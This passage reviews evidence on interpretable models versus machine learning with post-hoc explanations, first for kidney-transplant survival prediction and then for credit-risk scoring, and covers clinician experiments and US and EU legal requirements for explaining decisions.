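In *Machine learning does not outperform traditional statistical modelling* (2023), Truchot, Raynaud and colleagues tested whether machine learning could predict graft failure better than the Cox-based score. They trained six models on the 4,000 French patients: three kinds of forest, two support vector machines (which look for a boundary between high- and low-risk patients) and a boosted-tree model. They tested the models on 2,214 patients from elsewhere in Europe, 1,537 from North America and 671 from South America. Of all 8,422 patients, 1,081 lost their grafts.

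*Predicting Long Term Kidney-Allograft Failure* (Truchot, Raynaud and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference report on the project, gives the results by region, with a somewhat larger European group. The machine-learning models could use 24 variables.

| Patients | Best machine-learning model | iBox |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.788 | 0.808 |
| Rest of Europe | 0.809 | 0.796 |
| North America | 0.856 | 0.859 |
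| South America | 0.885 | 0.882 |

The French row favours iBox because its developers had fitted it to these same patients, whereas the team tested the other models on patients it had set aside. The remaining rows favour machine learning because they show only the best model in each region, which was a different type of forest each time. It is fair to call the result a tie, since sixteen extra variables and more flexible models added almost nothing to the ranking, and Truchot and colleagues report that iBox had the lowest Brier score overall. Loupy is the senior author of this comparison and also led the team that built iBox, so evidence from other groups is valuable.

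The American study *Machine learning to predict transplant outcomes* (Bae, Massie and colleagues, 2020) gave a Cox model and machine-learning models the same variables. Earlier studies had often given the machine-learning models extra variables, so a better result could have come from the variables and not the method. The researchers used registry records of 133,431 adults who had received a kidney from a deceased donor, training the models on data from 190 transplant centres and testing them on data from 82 others. Their Cox model let the effects of continuous variables, such as age, change slope at chosen points, which made it close to an additive model.

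| Outcome | Measure | Cox | Boosted trees | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graft failure | C-index | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.638 |
| | Integrated Brier score | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Death | C-index | 0.708 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| | Integrated Brier score | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| Either | C-index | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| | Integrated Brier score | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.208 |

The three models ranked patients equally well, and the Cox model's predicted probabilities had the lowest error for every outcome. Bae and colleagues suspect that all three had reached the limit of what the registry's variables can predict.

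These C-indexes are far below iBox's 0.81 because the American models used only what doctors knew at the time of the transplant. iBox also uses later test results, including how well the new kidney is filtering. Gogna, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, found the same pattern across the field. Graft-survival models that make their prediction before or at the transplant had a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for models that start at a fixed time afterwards. This difference is much larger than the typical difference between methods. But the better-scoring models can't help a surgeon decide whether to accept a donor kidney, because they need information from after the transplant.

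Gogna and colleagues reviewed 217 reports, which contained 28 comparisons of machine learning and regression on the same patients. Twenty concerned graft survival. The other eight concerned delayed graft function, a yes-or-no outcome that usually means the patient needs dialysis in the first week after transplant. The median advantage of machine learning was 0.01. It scored more than 0.02 higher than regression in 11 comparisons and more than 0.02 lower in seven.

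The extreme results came mostly from small studies. In one with 378 patients, machine learning scored 0.965 and regression 0.766, while in another with 523, machine learning scored 0.148 lower. Among the ten comparisons with at least 10,000 patients, machine learning scored at least 0.03 higher in three. In the other seven, it scored at most 0.01 higher or no higher at all. Two of those three compared machine learning with an older published score that used different variables, not with a regression fitted to the same data.

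Nearly all this research has serious weaknesses. Of the 212 reports that weren't limited to children, Gogna and colleagues rated 208 at high risk of bias, often because there were too few events for the number of variables or because nobody had checked calibration. They conclude that the evidence doesn't show machine learning to be better or worse than regression. That is a fair summary of the 28 comparisons, but the large studies make a big advantage for machine learning unlikely on ordinary registry data.

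In two national studies of kidney transplants, Cox models predicted about as well as machine-learning models. In Australia, *Development and validation of a risk index to predict kidney graft survival* compared models on 7,365 transplants with 98 recorded characteristics. A Cox model with seven variables tied with a random survival forest for the best C-index, 0.67. In Britain, Salaün, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting graft and patient outcomes following kidney transplantation*, trained neural networks that performed about as well as a Cox model, then used post-hoc explanations to check whether the predictions made medical sense. The explanations may well have been useful for that check, but a hospital could have used the Cox model with about the same accuracy and checked its formula directly.

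### A large gain in Dutch breast cancer records

In *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions*, Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues (2021) report one of the clearest successes for a black box with explanations. They used nine variables to predict survival for 36,658 Dutch women after surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. A boosted-tree model had a C-index of 0.73, compared with about 0.63 for the Cox model.

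The team then calculated SHAP values for both models on the log-hazard scale, where the Cox model's effects are straight lines but the boosted model's were not. The boosted model's predicted risk rose with tumour size up to about 45 millimetres and then levelled off. Having no affected lymph nodes lowered the predicted risk, and having even one raised it. The largest interaction was between age and cancer stage. A more advanced stage raised the risk considerably for women under 60 but made less difference for older women. Moncada-Torres and colleagues attribute at least part of the boosted model's higher score to such curves and interactions.

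An additive model could represent all the patterns they describe. The plateau in tumour size and the jump at the first affected node each need only a curve for one variable, and the link between age and stage needs one interaction term. Moncada-Torres and colleagues considered adding curves and interactions to the Cox model, but objected that this takes a lot of work and is likely to overfit. That objection applies less to modern additive models, because they learn the curves automatically and analysts can test them on held-out patients. Such models recovered most of a black box's advantage on the American cancer records discussed earlier.

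Nobody tried an additive model on the Dutch data, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown. The team could have measured it with the same boosting software, because boosting trees that split only once produces an additive model. Their search for good settings allowed such trees but selected a maximum depth of five splits. This suggests that deeper trees ranked patients better, but it doesn't show by how much, and the team tried only 25 combinations of settings.

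Two other details make the gain of 0.10 hard to interpret. A random survival forest can also learn curves and interactions, yet it scored about the same as the Cox model. The Cox model's score also looks too low given its coefficients. Its hazard ratio for age is 1.055 per year, and the women's ages had a standard deviation of 14 years. If the ages were normally distributed and the hazard ratio were accurate, ranking the women by age alone would give a C-index of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but the Cox model scored 0.63 with age and eight other variables. The Cox model may have been fitted badly or scored incorrectly. A well-fitted, correctly scored one might have come much closer to the boosted trees.

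### Heart transplants and liver surgery

*Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation* (Liou, Mostofsky and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain Cox model with seven other methods on 7,160 American heart recipients, 506 of whom died within a year. In a final test on a held-out tenth of the patients, a forest model had the highest C-index, 0.628, and the plain Cox model had the lowest, 0.585.

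The second-best method, at 0.627, was a boosted Cox model, which still gives a readable formula. The forest therefore beat the best readable model by 0.001, and most of its lead over the plain Cox model probably reflects how the team fitted the plain model. After the team turned categories into separate yes-or-no columns, the data had 114 columns and about four deaths per column, while the usual rule of thumb is at least ten.

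Even the gap of 0.043 may be partly due to chance. The final test group would have contained only about 50 deaths, which gives each C-index a standard error of roughly 0.04. In repeated tests on the other patients, no machine-learning method was significantly better than the Cox model, and two penalised versions of it (the lasso and the elastic net) were significantly worse.

The study also shows that models can predict less well over time. In October 2018 the United States changed its rules for deciding who receives a donor heart. When Liou and colleagues applied models trained on earlier patients to people who had their transplants after the change, the forest's C-index fell from 0.656 to 0.616 and the plain Cox model's from 0.610 to 0.573. The more flexible forest declined about as much as the Cox model, and both would need updating.

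A small Norwegian study gives a reason not to judge the Cox model only by how well it ranks patients. In *Explainable AI–based prognostication of patients with resectable colorectal liver metastases*, Kumar, Drejian and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 245 people who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The forest ranked patients best in the training data. The Cox model ranked them best in both test groups, though the differences between models were small. Its C-index was 0.65 for 105 patients from the same period and 0.59 for 88 from an earlier trial.

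On those 88 patients, however, the Cox model's integrated Brier score was 0.426, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would achieve. The neural network DeepSurv scored 0.204. The software may be responsible for this gap. All four models from the Cox model's software library, including the forest and the boosted trees, scored between 0.39 and 0.46, while the two neural networks from another library scored 0.20 and 0.24. A hospital would need to find the cause before giving any patient a probability from the Cox model.

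### Doctors' predictions compared with a formula

An imperfect model can still help if doctors' own predictions are worse. To compare iBox with doctors, researchers gave nine transplant physicians the anonymised records of 400 patients one year after their transplants. The physicians were three residents, three fellows (doctors in specialist training) and three senior specialists. Each record contained 44 items of information. Without seeing iBox's predictions, the physicians estimated each kidney's chance of surviving seven more years. Of the 400 kidneys, 84 later failed.

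iBox had a C-index of 0.789, and the physicians' scores ranged from 0.638 to 0.786. The gap was wider for the probabilities themselves. iBox's typical calibration error was about 6 percentage points, compared with between 9 and 36 for the physicians, who mostly overestimated the risk. One of the fellows ranked the patients almost exactly as well as iBox but had the worst calibration of all, with a median prediction of only 40% survival. A patient who heard that figure might have agreed to a biopsy or to stronger drugs that she didn't need.

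The physicians also disagreed with each other. To find out what drove their estimates, the researchers trained a random survival forest for each physician and ranked the variables by importance, in effect producing a post-hoc explanation of a human expert. Nearly all the physicians relied on the kidney's filtration rate, but they agreed on little else. For three of the nine, antibodies against the donor, one of iBox's eight factors, were not among the ten most important variables. These rankings have the usual weaknesses of importance scores, but the physicians' predictions also differed, so the disagreement was not just an artifact of the rankings.

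The comparison somewhat favours iBox, because the 400 patients came from the group its developers had used to build it. The physicians also worked from a screen and couldn't examine or question the patients. Most importantly, the study compared physicians with iBox and did not test physicians using it. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review from October 2026, warns that accurate predictions are not evidence of better transplant decisions or outcomes. Gogna and colleagues found that none of the studies in their review measured a model's effect on clinical decisions.

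### What explanations do to decisions

Experiments outside survival analysis give some idea of how doctors respond to explanations. In a 2025 study by Sujeong Hur and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, 63 doctors made transfusion decisions for surgical patients before and after seeing a model's advice. Some saw only the advice, some also saw a SHAP plot, and some saw the advice, the plot and an explanation in clinical language. The researchers measured how far doctors moved from their first answer towards the advice. A doctor who planned two units of blood, read advice to prepare four and settled on three would have moved halfway and scored 0.5.

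Doctors' average acceptance of the model's advice was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with the SHAP plot, and 0.73 with the plot and the clinical explanation. They evidently found plain language more persuasive than a chart of contributions, but greater acceptance helps only when the model is right.

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when an AI model advising clinicians is wrong. They showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians also saw predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also received explanations, which were maps showing the areas of the chest X-ray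 that had influenced the model.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The maps for the biased models highlighted areas with little bearing on the disease, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians evidently didn't act on it. The result may not apply fully to survival models. A map of an X-ray can't show that the model is using the patient's age. A SHAP chart for hospital records or a table of Cox coefficients would list age, but the clinicians in this experiment saw neither.

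Explanations of tabular data have had mixed results too. Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis. AI suggestions changed the doses, but adding a simple explanation based on the importance of each variable did not make the suggestions more influential. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness didn't predict whether the explanations had changed their decisions, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between explanation methods. In a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, Maia Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices less accurate when the recommendations came with short, easily understood explanations.

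All four experiments used explanations of individual predictions, the kind Rudin distrusts. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) instead tested showing people the model itself. In a series of experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight variables. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

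People who saw the two-variable model's weights were best at working out what it would predict for a new apartment, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

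This challenges the view that visible formulas protect people from errors, but the participants were not property experts, had little at stake and spent little time with the model. Rudin's examples involve specialists who study a model before anyone uses it, as doctors did when they found that asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients. Finding an absurd coefficient in a published table differs from noticing that a sensible formula fails for one unusual case.

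Few experiments compare interpretable models directly with black boxes. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in two public-policy settings, again without survival data. They tested whether participants could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important variable, and asked how well participants thought they understood the model. Black boxes could be as understandable to the participants as interpretable models. This supports Lipton's point that a model's form doesn't guarantee understanding, but people can also feel they understand an explanation unfaithful to the model.

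No experiment described here randomly assigned doctors to use either a readable survival model or a black box with explanations and then compared their decisions. Without such an experiment, the case for readable models in medicine rests mainly on their accuracy and on what experts can find by inspecting them before they are used. The results from Jabbour and Poursabzi-Sangdeh suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on individual doctors to catch a model's errors during a busy shift, whichever kind of model it chooses.

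### What medical device rules ask doctors to review

American law gives weight to a doctor's ability to check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The FDA can regulate software that doesn't meet the conditions as a device, and its maker may then have to show that it is safe and effective.

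The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety and performance and to tell users about a device's limits, but it doesn't require them to explain each prediction. The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs approval from an independent assessor. Such a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the people overseeing it must be able to override it and stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

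Neither set of rules requires a model to be interpretable by design. A doctor can review a published Cox score like iBox fairly easily, since she can see all eight factors and recalculate the result. It is less clear what she can review in a random survival forest with a SHAP chart, since the chart doesn't show how the prediction would change if one variable changed.

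## Credit risk and the duty to give reasons

Lenders use the same kinds of survival model as hospitals, but the law often requires them to explain a refusal to an applicant who never sees the model. Their choice between an interpretable model and a black box with post-hoc explanations is therefore partly a legal one.

### Why lenders predict the time of default

Suppose a bank lends €10,000, repayable in 36 equal monthly instalments, and recovers 40% of the outstanding balance if the borrower defaults. Ignoring interest, a borrower who stops paying after six instalments owes €8,333 and costs the bank €5,000. One who stops after 30 instalments owes €1,667 and costs the bank €1,000. A model that predicts only whether borrowers default does not distinguish between them.

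Banks also need the timing for their accounts. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, they set money aside for expected credit losses, which Botha, Gabru and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9*, describe as a probability-weighted sum of cash shortfalls. A bank can estimate this by adding up, over all future months,

probability of default in that month × balance owed × share not recovered,

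with a discount for later losses. Setting aside too little puts the bank's solvency at risk, and setting aside too much ties up money it could lend.

Because lenders record payments monthly, they often predict the hazard for each month instead of a continuous hazard. The mortgage model of Fang (2026), in *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk*, starts from

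log-odds of default this month = baseline for the loan's age + weighted sum of the borrower's and loan's characteristics.

Loans that are still running count as censored, so the bank can learn from recent lending without waiting decades for the mortgages to end. The weights here are constant, but *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) points out that a risk factor's effect can change over the life of a loan, especially a long one.

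Early repayment is a competing event for default. Da Silva and Alvares measured how accounting for this changes estimated default risk, using loans from Bondora, an Estonian peer-to-peer lending platform. When they treated early repayment as ordinary censoring, they estimated a 12-month default risk of 22.2%, compared with 20.0% when they treated it as a competing event. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for borrowers with the best rating and 3.9 points for those with the worst. A lender that made this mistake would therefore overstate risk most for the applicants it was already most likely to refuse.

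### Reasons from a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which are point scores like the medical ones described earlier. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the points for one variable in a model from Rudin's group. The variable is an outside agency's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, and more points mean a higher risk of default.

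| External estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The algorithm learned these points as a series of steps, under a monotonicity constraint that prevents a more favorable estimate from raising an applicant's predicted risk. A lender therefore does not have to give a good credit record as a reason for refusing someone credit.

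Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four variables, whose points add on the log-hazard scale, and accepts anyone with 1.5 points or fewer. An applicant with 2.4 points is refused. Her hazard of default is exp(0.9), or about 2.5, times that of someone at the limit. To find the main reasons for the refusal, the lender compares her points for each variable with an average.

| Variable | Her points | Average of people just accepted | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
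|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Length of credit history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.5 | +0.9 | 1.4 | +1.0 |

The applicant's main problem is the share of her available credit that she uses if the lender compares her with people it only just accepted, but her missed payments if it compares her with all applicants. The official commentary on the American rules allows either method, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully give her reasons in different orders.

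The order can matter to her. If she reduced her credit use enough to score zero for it, her total would fall to 1.5 and the lender would accept her. Removing the missed payments would leave her at 1.7, which is still too high. She could work this out from the full scorecard, but not from a letter that lists only the reasons.

### Reasons from a black box

Lenders can use SHAP values to find the reasons for a black-box model's score, because the model has no scorecard points to compare. The software calculates how much each variable contributed to the applicant's score, ranks the contributions that raised her predicted risk, and translates the largest into standard phrases such as "too many missed payments".

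For a scorecard, SHAP gives the same answer as the table. If the software lets the variables vary independently, a variable's SHAP value on the points scale is the applicant's points minus the average in the reference group. The methods differ when variables interact. Suppose a black box refuses any applicant who has missed a payment or uses more than 80% of her credit limit. Half of all applicants have each problem, independently, so it refuses 75% of them. For an applicant with both problems, each problem gets a SHAP value of 12.5 percentage points towards refusal. These values correctly identify both problems, but they don't show that she has to fix both. If she only pays down her cards and applies again, the model will still refuse her because of the missed payment.

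Chen and colleagues give an example of messages that a credit agency might send a customer about one secret score. In one, the agency praises her for using less than 30% of her available credit and adds that lower is better. In another, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. She could act on both messages, because opening an account raises her available credit and so lowers the share she uses, although Chen and colleagues consider them contradictory because one seems to encourage using less credit and the other opening more accounts. But she can't tell whether opening an account would improve her score without knowing how the formula combines the two factors.

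### The FICO challenge

The FICO loan data mentioned earlier come from a 2018 challenge in which the company asked researchers to predict default and explain their predictions. It released about 10,000 anonymised applications by American homeowners for credit secured on their homes. The outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years, so the task was yes-or-no prediction without censoring. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), entrants also had to make the predicted risk only rise or only fall as some of the variables increased.

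FICO did not require a readable model, but Rudin's group submitted one. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original paper on the entry, raises the possibility that the company would have preferred to keep a "secret sauce" and explain it afterwards. The model sorts the 23 variables into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history, and a small scorecard for each group produces a risk between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of the ten risks determines the final prediction.

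Chen and colleagues later compared this model with many others. Some used the original variables, and others used the same bands as the readable model.

| Model | Accuracy with bands | Accuracy with original variables |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | |
| Ordinary additive scorecard | 73.6% | |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% |
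| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

Preparing the variables improved accuracy more than switching to a black box did. But the comparison may understate what black boxes can do. Boosted trees choose their own cut-offs and shouldn't need ready-made bands, so their lower accuracy on the original variables suggests that they were overfitting. The second layer of the readable model added almost nothing to accuracy, but it lets a loan officer look at ten group scores before examining any details.

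For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the model produced four reasons. Two concerned missed payments, and the other two were that the average age of her accounts was at most 48 months and that it was at most 69 months. The last two reasons use the same variable, and anyone who meets the 48-month condition also meets the 69-month one, so the four reasons cover only three variables. Even a readable model therefore needs an extra step to turn its output into a sensible letter to the applicant.

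The group received a special recognition award from FICO. An IBM team with an even simpler model won first place in the empirical evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that this model had two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best models. The evaluators showed data scientists a model's explanations and asked them to guess its predictions. This test favors models that people can apply in their heads, such as one with two short rules.

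*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that a person could do well on this task without good explanations, by using an accurate but unreadable algorithm. The test also involved experts rather than borrowers. The same paper uses counterfactual explanations of a model trained on the FICO data to show what a borrower might want. For one refused applicant, the only thing wrong with the application was the missing external estimate. She could contest that refusal without understanding the rest of the model.

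### Accuracy on loan data

More recent studies mostly find small differences between readable models and black boxes. In a 2026 study described in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, Zhao and colleagues predicted default month by month in a real credit card portfolio. Their additive model, built from boosted trees, was about as accurate as a standard model. This suggests that the additive model's curves added little in this portfolio, but it doesn't show how either model would compare with a black box.

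Da Silva and Alvares compared a Cox model with a boosted one when they rebuilt the published Bondora study.

| Model | Published C-index | Rebuilt C-index | Integrated Brier score | Defaults in its safest group | Loans in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.659 | 0.656 | 0.547 | 17.2% | 791 |
| Boosted Cox | 0.674 | 0.650 | 0.481 | 14.9% | 467 |

The boosted model's published advantage in ranking disappeared, possibly because the original paper did not report all its settings. Its safest group still had fewer defaults, but that group was also much smaller, and a lender that picks fewer borrowers can be choosier. A fair comparison would select the same number of loans with each model. The boosted model had the better Brier score, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would achieve. In a separate calibration check, the Cox model had the smaller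 average error, at 1.9 percentage points against 3.3. These results are too inconsistent for a lender to use either model's probabilities to set interest rates without further work.

In a survival benchmark, Botha and colleagues used records of 653,317 mortgages from a large South African bank to predict whether and when the bank would write off a defaulted loan. They combined each prediction with an estimate of the loss if a write-off occurred. A month-by-month hazard model did better in this role than a survival tree or a logistic regression that ignored time. But a simpler regression that predicted the loss directly gave the best loss estimates, so modelling the timing isn't always worth the extra work. They also cite a 2012 comparison of 24 techniques for estimating such losses, in which Loterman and colleagues found that black boxes such as neural networks did about as well as a two-stage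 combination of logistic and linear regression.

Most other comparisons predict only whether a borrower defaults. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that forests and boosted trees consistently outperformed logistic regression and single decision trees. It did not include an additive model, which could have captured curved effects. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that a readable model with few variables performed about as well as a black box on loans from the American platform Lending Club.

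A lender can also keep the black box but constrain it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees on five credit datasets with and without monotonicity constraints. The constraints lowered the AUC by between zero and 2.9% of its value, where 2.9% of an AUC of 0.80 is about 0.023. The reduction was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and greatest on small ones with many constrained variables. The constrained model is still a black box, but if the lender has constrained income, a higher income can't count against an applicant, which rules out the most absurd reasons with little loss of AUC.

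### Explaining a loan while it is running

After granting a loan, lenders keep collecting information such as the balance and any missed payments. These variables are closely related to default, and their future values depend on whether the borrower keeps paying. SurvLIME, which fits a Cox model around one person's prediction, cannot represent inputs that change in this way.

*JointLIME* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin‐Barragan, 2024) replaces the Cox model with a two-part joint model. The first part fits a smooth curve to the changing variable and forecasts its later values. The second predicts the monthly log-odds of default from that curve and the borrower's fixed characteristics. As in SurvLIME, the software creates artificial borrowers similar to the real one and chooses coefficients that bring the joint model's survival curves as close as possible to the black box's. Each variable, including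 the changing one, gets one coefficient.

They tested the method on 10,399 American mortgages from late 1999, about 2.3% of which defaulted within 35 months. The black-box model was Dynamic-DeepHit, a neural network for repeated measurements. The input that changed over time was the gap between the loan's agreed interest rate and the rate implied by the borrower's remaining balance. A borrower who pays on schedule has a gap of zero.

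For 20 borrowers, the team added up the squared differences between the explanation's survival curve and the black box's over the 35 months. The total averaged 0.05 for JointLIME and 0.16 for SurvLIME. If the error is spread evenly over the months, the typical gaps in predicted survival are about 4 and 7 percentage points. Even JointLIME's 4-point gap is larger than the 2.3% default rate, and in the worst case both methods were off by about 19 points. SurvLIME was also at a disadvantage, because the team had to give it the changing variable as 35 separate inputs and fill in missing months with averages.

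One of the explanations may misrepresent the role of a borrower's interest gap in the network's prediction. The gap fluctuated widely, while predicted survival stayed near 100% for about half the period and then declined gently. The joint model could match this curve only by giving the gap a coefficient near zero. A reader would conclude that the network ignored the gap, but it may have used the gap in a way that the joint model's formula can't express. The team could have checked by changing the gap and running the network again.

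Since this information exists only after a loan begins, JointLIME can't explain why a lender refused a new applicant. It is more useful for reviewing existing loans, for example when a bank wants to know why a model has flagged a borrower who is still paying.

### When an explanation is used as a rule

If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was below one threshold and her debts were above another, she may reasonably assume that it refuses everyone in that position. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested whether LIME's explanations are accurate when read this way. The models were sets of rules, each of which refused anyone who met all its conditions. They turned LIME's explanations into similar rules and applied those rules to new applicants.

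| Dataset | Applicants the model accepts but LIME's rules refuse |
|---|---|
| FICO | 19.78% |
| German credit | 15.71% |
| Loan approval | 3.33% |

On the FICO data, the explanations wrongly implied a refusal for about one in five of the people the model would have accepted. The team pooled explanations from many queries and counted an applicant as an error if she matched any of them, so this figure is not the share of explanations that were wrong. LIME also normally explains a prediction for one person by giving each variable a weight that is meant to hold only near that person. Still, the test shows what can go wrong when a lender rewrites such an explanation as a general reason. The test used yes-or-no models, so the error rates for survival models could differ.

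### Faithful reasons from a secret model

Zhong and colleagues want lenders to use readable models, but recognise that companies fear having their models copied. A competitor could submit many invented applications, record the decisions and train its own model to reproduce them. Faithful reasons would speed this up, because each one reveals the outcome for a whole group of people.

Their solution is to give a true reason that covers as few people as possible. Suppose a model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. The lender could tell a 19-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits this description, but a competitor doesn't learn that the model also refuses older people with incomes below 5,000. The software adds up to three extra conditions, chosen to exclude as many other people as possible.

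The team simulated competitors who could submit 2,000 applications. On the FICO and German data, the competitors' copies of the lender's model were usually less accurate when the lender added conditions to the original rule than when it gave that rule unchanged. Sometimes the competitor learned hardly more than if the lender had given no reasons. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset, and no method can stop a competitor who submits enough applications from copying the model.

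However, the applicant may conclude that her age contributed to the refusal and that she should try again at 21, even though the model would still refuse her. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could have used an equivalent model with two rules, one for low earners aged 20 or under and one for older low earners. The reason she was given would then be exactly one of that model's rules. Their argument is logically correct, but it shows that an explanation can be faithful by their definition and still mislead someone about what to change. A lender could reduce the harm by adding only conditions that nobody would mistake for advice, but it would then have fewer ways to hide the rule.

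### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

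Zhong and colleagues infer that the law requires completely faithful explanations, which reveal the reasoning the model used. Under the commentary, however, a lender need only name the right factors and can leave out the cut-offs, the weights and how the factors combine. "Length of credit history" could be a sufficient reason even if the applicant doesn't learn how long a history she needs. Zhong and colleagues' own method might conflict with the commentary, because an extra condition about age is not a factor the original model scored.

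American law therefore lets lenders use models that people can't read, but the reasons they give must reflect what the model did, and post-hoc explanations don't always do so. When SHAP accounts for correlations, for example, it can attribute part of a score to a variable that the model doesn't use, and a reason based on that variable would be inaccurate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use the excuse that its algorithm is too complex to understand. It warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

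The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of these circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

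The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

This ruling doesn't clearly favour either interpretable models or post-hoc explanation. The words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that describes some other process, so they support a demand for faithfulness. But a lender with a black box could change the applicant's data, run the model again and report the result, which would be true of the model. A lender with a readable scorecard could not satisfy the court by sending her a table of 200 point values, because it would still have to explain which ones mattered in her case.

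The revised Consumer Credit Directive deals specifically with lending. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic involved. These rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They too regulate what the consumer receives and leave the choice of model to the lender.

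The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the duties of transparency and human oversight described for medical AI apply to them too. A person significantly affected by a decision can also request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. These provisions do not impose the ban on black boxes that Rudin proposes.

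The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its requirements on high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender needs to confirm which date is in force, but the GDPR already applies.

### Gaming and trade secrecy

Lenders' first objection to publishing a scorecard is that applicants would game it, raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If five accounts earn a better score than four, people could open an account they don't need. The model was trained on borrowers who had five accounts for ordinary reasons, so it would overestimate how likely these applicants are to repay.

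Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvements in creditworthiness. A borrower who pays off debt to improve her score does become a safer customer, but one who opens more accounts may not, because the number of accounts may only be a sign of financial experience. A lender could drop variables that are easy to manipulate and lose some accuracy, or keep them and check regularly whether people who have recently changed them still repay as predicted.

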